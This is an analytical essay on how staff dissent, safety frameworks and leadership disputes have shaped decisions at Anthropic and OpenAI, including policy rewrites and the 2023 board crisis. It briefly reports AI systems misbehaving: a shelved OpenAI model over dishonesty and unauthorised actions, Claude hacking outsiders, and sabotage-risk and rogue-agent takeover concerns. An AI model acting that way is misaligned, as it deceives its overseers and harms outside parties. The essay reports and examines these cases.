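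Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior safety staff at Anthropic sent Amodei a Slack message in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were concerned that people could use the model to help create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. A message like this takes little effort to send and goes directly to the person who can delay the launch. Anthropic released the model that month under its ordinary level of protection, but warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards. The warning suggests that the company took the concern seriously, even though it did not delay the model.

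Some authors bypass the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did when he sent OpenAI's board memos about Altman. Others keep private notes. The New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Such notes can be valuable to a historian, but his colleagues could not learn from them whether anyone else shared their views.

### Questions, threads and memes

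Google has long let employees vote on questions for its all-hands meetings. In December 2022, CNBC reported, one of the top-rated questions was whether ChatGPT's success meant that Google had missed an opportunity, since it had owned a similar chatbot for some time. At that meeting, Jeff Dean defended caution by pointing to the risk to Google's reputation. The votes showed executives and everyone else at the meeting that many employees shared the concern. Google reversed course within months, but ChatGPT's popularity explains that better than the question does.

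Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. A promotional example contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the company's shares fell sharply. Employees criticized the launch on Memegen, an internal page where they post and vote on memes. According to CNBC, one popular post called it "rushed, botched, and myopic" and told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to think about the long term again. A week after the announcement, Pichai asked staff to spend two to four hours testing Bard, though the bad publicity could have prompted this even without the employees' criticism.

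Employees can criticise a chief executive with less risk by joking than by objecting formally, and votes on the joke show roughly how many colleagues agree, though a joke is a poor way to explain what the company should do differently. Criticism is even less risky on Blind, an app where employees of many companies post under pseudonyms after confirming a work email address. But readers cannot tell whether the writer worked on the project or heard about it secondhand.

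Anthropic's staff argue more openly. Every employee has a Slack channel, called a "notebook", that colleagues can read and comment on, according to Digital Today. The company's head of growth described the system on a podcast in April 2026 and said he encourages people to "argue with Dario". After one all-hands meeting, an employee objected in Amodei's notebook to how he had phrased something, which started a debate.

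That employee took a real risk in front of the whole company. But the source is a senior manager praising his employer, and his example concerns something Amodei said. A case where Amodei changed a plan after such an argument would be stronger evidence that the notebooks affect decisions.

### From a Slack post to a public apology

In late February 2026, talks broke down between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, the Secretary of War called the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

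Amodei wrote to his staff within a few hours. He later described the text as an unpolished Slack message in an interview with The Economist, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026). The Information obtained the message on 4 March, and the next day he published an apology, *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

| Subject | Post to staff, 27 February | Public statement, 5 March |
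|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deal | "Safety theater" | A deal that OpenAI itself later called confusing |
| Altman | His public statements were "straight up lies" | No mention |
| The administration | Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise" | Anthropic has "much more in common" with the Department of War than differences |

Amodei had also called OpenAI's staff "gullible". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that this annoyed people who had sympathised with Anthropic, since many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting its position. The insult might have united Anthropic's staff on Friday, but by Thursday it had offended the company's allies. Amodei apologised for the tone and said the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

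Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that the memo had put negotiations in jeopardy. Semafor's *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the memo made the White House furious and encouraged officials to carry out their threat. The memo cannot be the whole cause of the designation, because the government had announced the designation before Amodei wrote anything, and its formal letter reached Anthropic on the day of the leak. Officials also had an interest in blaming Amodei.

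Albergotti thought the memo was bound to leak. But Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only two leaks among Amodei's many long posts, this memo and the Gulf message, so Amodei had some reason to expect privacy. Still, leaks became more likely as the company grew. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a given post. With 40 readers, the chance of a leak is 0.4%. With 2,500 it is 22%, and with 5,000 it is 39%.

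A leader who expects a memo to leak can write one that would be safe to publish, which tells staff less, or send it to fewer people. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, he wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and gave colleagues printed copies instead of using Google Docs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. Paper is harder to forward, but readers can't add shared comments. If they don't know who else has a copy, they are in the same position as Anna after her friend's private tip.

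### Who wins the argument

Amodei told Patel that everyone at Anthropic debates how best to accomplish the mission. On a favourable reading, this debate lets staff correct their leaders before a mistake becomes serious. The objection in Amodei's notebook and the safety team's message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet support this reading. Even Vendrov, the early employee who kept his doubts to himself, found the company's leaders responsive to criticism.

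A culture that settles questions by argument gives power to whoever argues best. That is often the chief executive, who has more practice, knows more about the company's plans and can address everyone at once. According to 凤凰网, one investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a CEO.

Vendrov's memoir shows how this can feel to a junior employee, though he warns that he reconstructed the conversations from memory. Before he joined, he told a co-founder that governments would act on AI far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly and that they trusted him. Vendrov had no way to check this. Looking back, he thinks that was when he decided to take the job.

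One employee had expected to help set the strategy for using AI beneficially, but found that leaders had already made most of the decisions and were pursuing business such as automated customer support. He felt the company was not doing what mattered. When he could not win the arguments, he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He may have kept losing because his case was weak, or because his opponents knew more and had already chosen the plan. When he complained that he had no time for projects he believed in, his manager advised him to work longer hours and do both.

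At lunch, somebody remarked that the staff were all there because they worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate answered that some people just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. With only a moment's discomfort, the teammate had shown the table that not everyone shared a belief they treated as common knowledge.

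Leaders could correct the mood much more widely than other employees could. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would rather serve rice and beans. If a new employee had posted the same thing, colleagues would have read it as one person's taste in food.

Objections that people can put into words have an advantage in any debate. One of Vendrov's deepest worries was that the company was filling the world with AI characters that behaved like traumatised bureaucrats. He wrote in his journal that he didn't know why this was bad, but that it was. OpenAI's testers had the same difficulty in April 2025, when favourable test results outweighed their sense that a model was slightly "off".

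## Written safety commitments as settlements between factions

Safety staff do not have to win every argument just before a launch if the company has agreed in advance what it will do when a model looks dangerous. Labs publish such agreements as safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have published their own since.

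### How a framework works

A company starts by naming a capability it would consider dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Researchers then design tests to show when a model is nearing that threshold. If it is, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, these included security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat, and a trial in which world-class experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model. Staff write up the results for an advisory group or a designated officer, and senior executives make the final decision.

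The tests need a margin of safety because a model keeps improving between them. Anthropic planned to test whenever "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level at one test could reach almost four times that level by the next, which would still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

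A safety framework can work as a truce between safety and product staff. Safety staff get a threshold that executives have publicly accepted, and product staff get permission to carry on until a model reaches it. In Cyert and March's terms, the framework is one of the policy promises that hold a coalition together. It is easiest to agree on while models are far from the threshold, because product staff then give up almost nothing. The promise isn't tested until a model reaches the threshold, when it is harder to keep.

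Some of Anthropic's wording about its Responsible Scaling Policy is consistent with a truce between factions, though no company describes its framework that way. Anthropic called the policy an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching and training models. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and in 2025 it promised to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. Anthropic credits the policy with its filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it might otherwise have built more slowly.

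### Weak points

Many thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, all written before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used unmeasurable words such as "severe".

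Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Laboratory trials with people gave better evidence, but by the time the trials finished, Anthropic had more powerful models.

Companies also run the tests under time pressure. Anthropic reviewed its record in 2024 and found that it had finished one round three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and those in one subject had not been designed to provide the promised sixfold margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and by dropping the fixed margin.

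At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also decides what ambiguous passages mean. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and do not make clear who has a veto.

The same two people at Anthropic propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. It argued that very few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk. This is plausible, but a safety commitment gives safety staff less protection if executives can change it when a model is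 close to triggering it.

A change in February 2026 raises the same worry. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept a much higher one, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was some of the work the old threshold would have required.

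### What Anthropic promised about pausing

| Version | Commitment | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
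| 2.2, May 2025 | To restrict release and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals can show strong safety measures and it cannot yet match them | None needed, since the promise covers only these two cases |

The retreat began before 2026. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. A year later, it added an exception that allowed roughly the argument it had rejected. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

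Version 3 goes further by reversing the default. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. Staff who want to delay a model therefore have to show that one of those conditions holds, whereas previously those who wanted to go ahead had to justify an exception. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation many safety staff fear most.

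Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals. Protection against theft by most state agencies is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so safety staff can ask for a pause but cannot insist on one.

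### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' charge

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make the industry safe. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It added that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to notice when a model crossed a threshold, because it would then have to stop.

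Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Anthropic's defenders can point to the exception it added in 2024. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, described the policy as unilateral and the pause as perhaps its "most notable aspect", so people who took the promise at face value were reading it as Anthropic had presented it.

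GovAI's reviewers disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely and might encourage other companies to weaken their own rules.

The people who thought safety depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier prevailed over colleagues who wanted a rule that would bind the company even when its leaders thought stopping was a mistake. The winners probably included many safety staff, so the change does not look like a simple victory for product staff. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had spent years funding work on AI risk before he joined Anthropic.

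### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated models by the risk that remained after safeguards. It could not release a model if that risk was above "medium", or continue developing it if the risk was above "high". The April 2025 version replaced this scale with two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", that determine which safeguards a model needs.

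The 2025 version also added the clause on adjusting to less careful rivals. To use it, OpenAI must conclude, among other things, that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's exception from six months earlier, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Product staff can now cite a competitor's launch under the company's own rules, which they could not do in 2023.

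In 2026 OpenAI moved the other way. Its August pause rested partly on the possibility that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity, so safety staff did not have to prove that the model had reached that level. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, which made a delay more awkward. OpenAI's stricter November requirements also cover research and internal use, which gives safety staff a say much earlier than a test shortly before release does.

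But the stricter rules did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra that month with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, after it decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The 2023 rules might have allowed this too, because they also took safeguards into account. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over dishonesty and unauthorised actions, which the 2025 thresholds did not cover, so safety staff won that dispute through the company's judgement of the model rather than because it had crossed a threshold.

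### The statements of 12 September 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that executives at four companies, not including Meta, endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday. Amodei began at 10 a.m. with a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. An hour later Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

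Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, but otherwise the leaders endorsed a direction more than they made commitments. In an interview released that day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies might not agree on what "slow" or outside oversight meant.

Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, because otherwise projects in those countries would pull ahead. Two colleagues who accept this limit will still support very different delays if one thinks the lead is three months and the other thinks it is a year.

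David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know this was a bid to shape regulation in the companies' favour or an election-season trick. OpenAI paused training again 13 days later, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. These decisions count against Sacks's suspicion, although each company chose the length of its own delay.

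The Financial Times reported that the safety push had divided staff at OpenAI and Anthropic over how to carry it out. The argument had started before the statements. Three days earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had described a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies. The statements gave those researchers a principle to quote to their managers, but did not settle whose training run would be delayed, for how long, or who would check that rivals were delaying theirs too.

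### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the advocacy group Encode, responded with nine reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered him publicly and at length. Mowshowitz (2026) set out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's reply | What it shows |
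|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips | Ordinary business | Growth, but no clear defeat for safety staff |
| Deals for $500 billion of compute | Ordinary business | A long pause would now be much harder to afford |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Staff who want faster research are getting it |
| Heavy spending of compute on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business | The same, and it uses chips that safety work could use |
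| Version 3 of the scaling policy | Necessary flexibility | Those who put staying at the frontier first prevailed |
| A separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal deployment | Necessary flexibility | Executives kept their discretion |
| A letter to Congress blaming "misconfiguration" for Claude's hacking of outsiders | Could have been handled better | The company's defenders won at first, but it later retreated |
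| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | The frontier strategy in one sentence |
| A draft bill overriding many state AI laws | Could have been handled better | Policy staff accepted weaker state powers in return for federal rules |

Amodei added that the four business items came before the July petition. Fortune (2026) reported that in the petition, he and others asked for help building the tools for a slowdown. The timing answers a charge of hypocrisy, but fixed payments as large as those in the compute deals make it harder to keep the 2023 promise to be able to afford a pause.

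The law may partly explain the separate compliance framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a lawyer would want the legally enforceable document to promise less than the voluntary one.

Amodei offered a list of his own, all from the past year, and argued that these costly measures far outweighed Calvin's examples.

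| Amodei's item | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 | Policy staff won a politically risky fight, though Anthropic already published a framework |
| Very strict biological filters | Safety staff prevailed over customers' convenience |
| Delaying the general release of Mythos | Security concerns came before sales |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little, since an essay costs much less than a delay |
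| The clash with the Department of War | Leaders accepted a serious loss over how the military could use Claude |
| Support for export controls | Safety and competitive interests point the same way |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Anthropic gave up revenue, but also denied rivals its models |
| Long safety reports | Safety staff can publish findings that embarrass the company |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Generosity, with no direct effect on how it trains models |

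The biological filters and the Mythos delay are the strongest items, because both restricted a product that customers wanted. Only the filters followed from a written threshold. Version 3 of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations less than two months before Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz credited the company with real sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced it to act in several cases.

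Nothing on Amodei's list required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier. He defended this, writing that efforts to raise the industry's standards are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Safety staff at Anthropic have therefore tended to win when they wanted to restrict a product and to lose when they wanted a rule that might let a rival get ahead. The best evidence against this pattern is the pretraining delay Amodei announced a month later, which put some of Anthropic's lead at risk even though no written commitment required it.

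## Two splits at OpenAI: the founding of Anthropic and November 2023

Senior people at OpenAI twice lost patience with Sam Altman and tried to end a long dispute in one step. In late 2020, a group led by Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, resigned to found Anthropic. In November 2023, four of the company's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days. Many accounts describe both episodes as fights between people who cared about safety and people who cared about money.

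Several participants gave sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Their testimony added useful detail, but no court has decided whose account is right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it never weighed the merits (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

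### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This "merge-and-assist" clause was meant to prevent a race late in AGI development, when nobody would have time for precautions. OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals deserved help and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

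In 2019 OpenAI set up a company with capped returns for investors and negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed. That June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

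Amodei later said that this had betrayed 80% of the charter. That seems exaggerated, since OpenAI could still have stopped competing with a rival or lent it researchers without merging. But a merger was the strongest form of help, and an investor that wanted a return could now block it.

OpenAI has never used the clause, though its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it as a safeguard in 2023. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles* and wrote that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other developers before going further. He promised to explain changes in the company's principles but gave no reason for this one. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

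### Who would control the language models

The best account of the personal side is a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders.

After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all confirmed this understanding, although Brockman called it informal. The episode is therefore one of the best-supported examples of Altman giving people conflicting assurances.

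The next quarrel was over the GPT language models, which Alec Radford had begun and Dario Amodei's sister Daniela helped to lead. Brockman wanted to work on them. Dario, who directed research, wanted to keep him off the project, and Daniela offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified at being used in an argument between his bosses. Brockman stayed off the project, and Dario's team built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

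Altman tried to settle the dispute in November 2019. He made Amodei vice president of research, reporting directly to Altman, with as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. In return, Amodei agreed not to disparage projects he did not believe in. The settlement dealt with rank and credit, which were part of the problem, but did not restore trust.

A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her, and the meeting ended in shouting. He has since told the New Yorker that he remembers it a little differently, and that he accused them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused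 Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted him point by point, and he offered to withdraw it.

Late that year Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Sutskever wrote in a 2023 memo that Amodei had also wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever did not know the exact conditions, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright instead of giving no clear answer.

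### Why Anthropic's founders left

OpenAI's *Organizational update* (2020) presented the departure as friendly. It said that Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development, and that Amodei had told staff everyone shared the same goal. The group consisted of Dario and Daniela Amodei and nearly a dozen others. OpenAI also put Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, in charge of research, product and partnerships.

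Amodei has since been much less polite. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders and that they made the important decisions on governance, safety studies and releases, even though he led GPT-3. NDTV quotes him as doubting that OpenAI was serious about developing AI "the right way". Business Today (2026) reports that in June 2026 he said there was no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share.

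In November 2024, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling the technology. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and said the disagreement was over how to do it. His denial is useful evidence because the explanation he rejected would make Anthropic look good.

Just before leaving, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world through products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and prepare society for AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. So he had a different kind of company in mind, but he also wanted more power and a colleague removed. These demands are hard to separate from his concern for safety, because if he thought the wrong people were making decisions about a dangerous technology, he had a principled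 reason to want their jobs.

### The case against Altman in 2023

Three years later, the directors' main complaint was also about trust. Helen Toner testified that they dismissed Altman not for any single reason but for a pattern in "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). She had said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, learned from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. According to the New Yorker, Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefings.

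Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, supplied the longest list of complaints. After he raised his concerns with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

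Lawyers questioned Sutskever about these memos on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows how much he had relied on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots came from her. His claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour also came from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to check it with Lightcap. He had also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the company's safety board, but he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

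Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to be gentle with it. But he did not withdraw the main accusation. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he confirmed again at the trial that Altman had set executives against one another.

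Murati's own testimony gives firsthand support for the general pattern, but not for the claims about Y Combinator. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

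### Five days in November

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. Several directors left in 2023 for different reasons, and the board shrank to six. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the dismissal on 16 November, according to The Verge Today (2026), and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid", without giving examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company.

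The directors badly misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had made contact. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. A merger would have looked much like the help OpenAI's charter promised to a safer rival, though there is no public evidence that anyone invoked the clause.

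When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner, a director, answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The charter gave her some support, since the mission counts as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to achieve it. To employees, she sounded willing to destroy their company.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. By the end of Monday, 738 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who testified that he was trying to save the company.

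Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the board had acted within its powers, and that his conduct had not made dismissal necessary. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision to dismiss him.

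The firm produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders cannot see the evidence. The directors who oversaw the inquiry got their seats through the deal that reinstated Altman.

### How well "safety against commerce" fits

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety against commerce | Amodei's top demand in 2019 was the merger clause. In 2023 staff were arguing about safety, and some of the alleged deception concerned safety reviews. | Amodei had helped to sell GPT-3. Shear in 2023 and WilmerHale in 2024 both denied that a dispute over safety had caused the dismissal. |
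| Altman's candour | Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Toner made similar complaints, three of them under oath. | Sutskever did not check many of his examples, and Altman denies intending to deceive. |
| Personal distrust | Amodei refused to work with Brockman. Sutskever thought Altman had set him against his colleague Jakub Pachocki. | It does not explain why the three independent directors agreed. |
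| Board composition | Sutskever waited until Altman's allies had lost their majority. | It explains the timing, but not why anyone wanted Altman gone. |
| Money | Microsoft won a veto over mergers. In 2023 staff were about to sell shares. | It explains Altman's return better than his dismissal. |

Shear wrote publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. His denial is stronger evidence than the review's because the board that dismissed Altman had just appointed Shear, who had no obvious reason to help Altman. The staff letter also suggests that the dismissal was not simply a fight between factions. Only about 32 people did not sign it, so most of the company's safety staff probably did.

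The best-supported reason for the 2023 dismissal is the board's concern about the chief executive's candour. This was also a safety concern, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem even if they accept his launch schedule. Commercial success made that problem more serious, because the company was releasing more products and had more to lose from a delay. The personal struggle for control mattered more in 2020, since the conditions that Anthropic's founders set for staying at OpenAI were about who would hold power. Neither split was simply between people who wanted to sell AI and people who refused to.

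### Why the outcomes differed

| | Late 2020 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What Altman's opponents tried to do | Leave and start again | Remove him and keep the company |
| Staff support | About a dozen followed Amodei | 738 of about 770 backed Altman |
| Outside money | $124 million for Anthropic's first round | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed Altman |
| Compute | A new company could rent enough | Microsoft supplied OpenAI's chips |
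| What staff could lose | Shares in a company with little revenue | A chance to sell at a valuation of about $86 billion |

Amodei needed only a small team, and he already had one in the colleagues who had built GPT-3 together and knew how to repeat the work. Neuron Makers reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had put his fortune into work on threats to human survival, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, before the company had a product. One outside estimate put the compute for training GPT-3 at under $5 million, so the round was enough to enter the field. By 2023 that amount was no longer enough. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, according to Altman.

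The directors faced a harder task because they needed nearly everyone to stay. They could dismiss Altman, but they could not offer a replacement whom the staff trusted. They also kept the evidence against him secret, and Murati, their main source for it, publicly took his side.

Microsoft's offer then removed most of the risk in opposing the board. Employees who threaten to resign together normally have to worry about who would pay them and where they would get chips. Microsoft could provide both salaries and chips, and it had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Signing the letter also helped protect the share sale, which might have collapsed if colleagues left. The letter is therefore strong evidence that staff wanted the company to survive, but weaker evidence that they thought Altman had been honest.

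Microsoft's power came from the investment that Amodei had tried to limit in 2019. In the 2026 trial, OpenAI's side asked Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, whether developing AI required the enormous computing power that Microsoft supplied. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Most of her colleagues in 2023 probably did not want to give up that computing power.

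### The people who stayed

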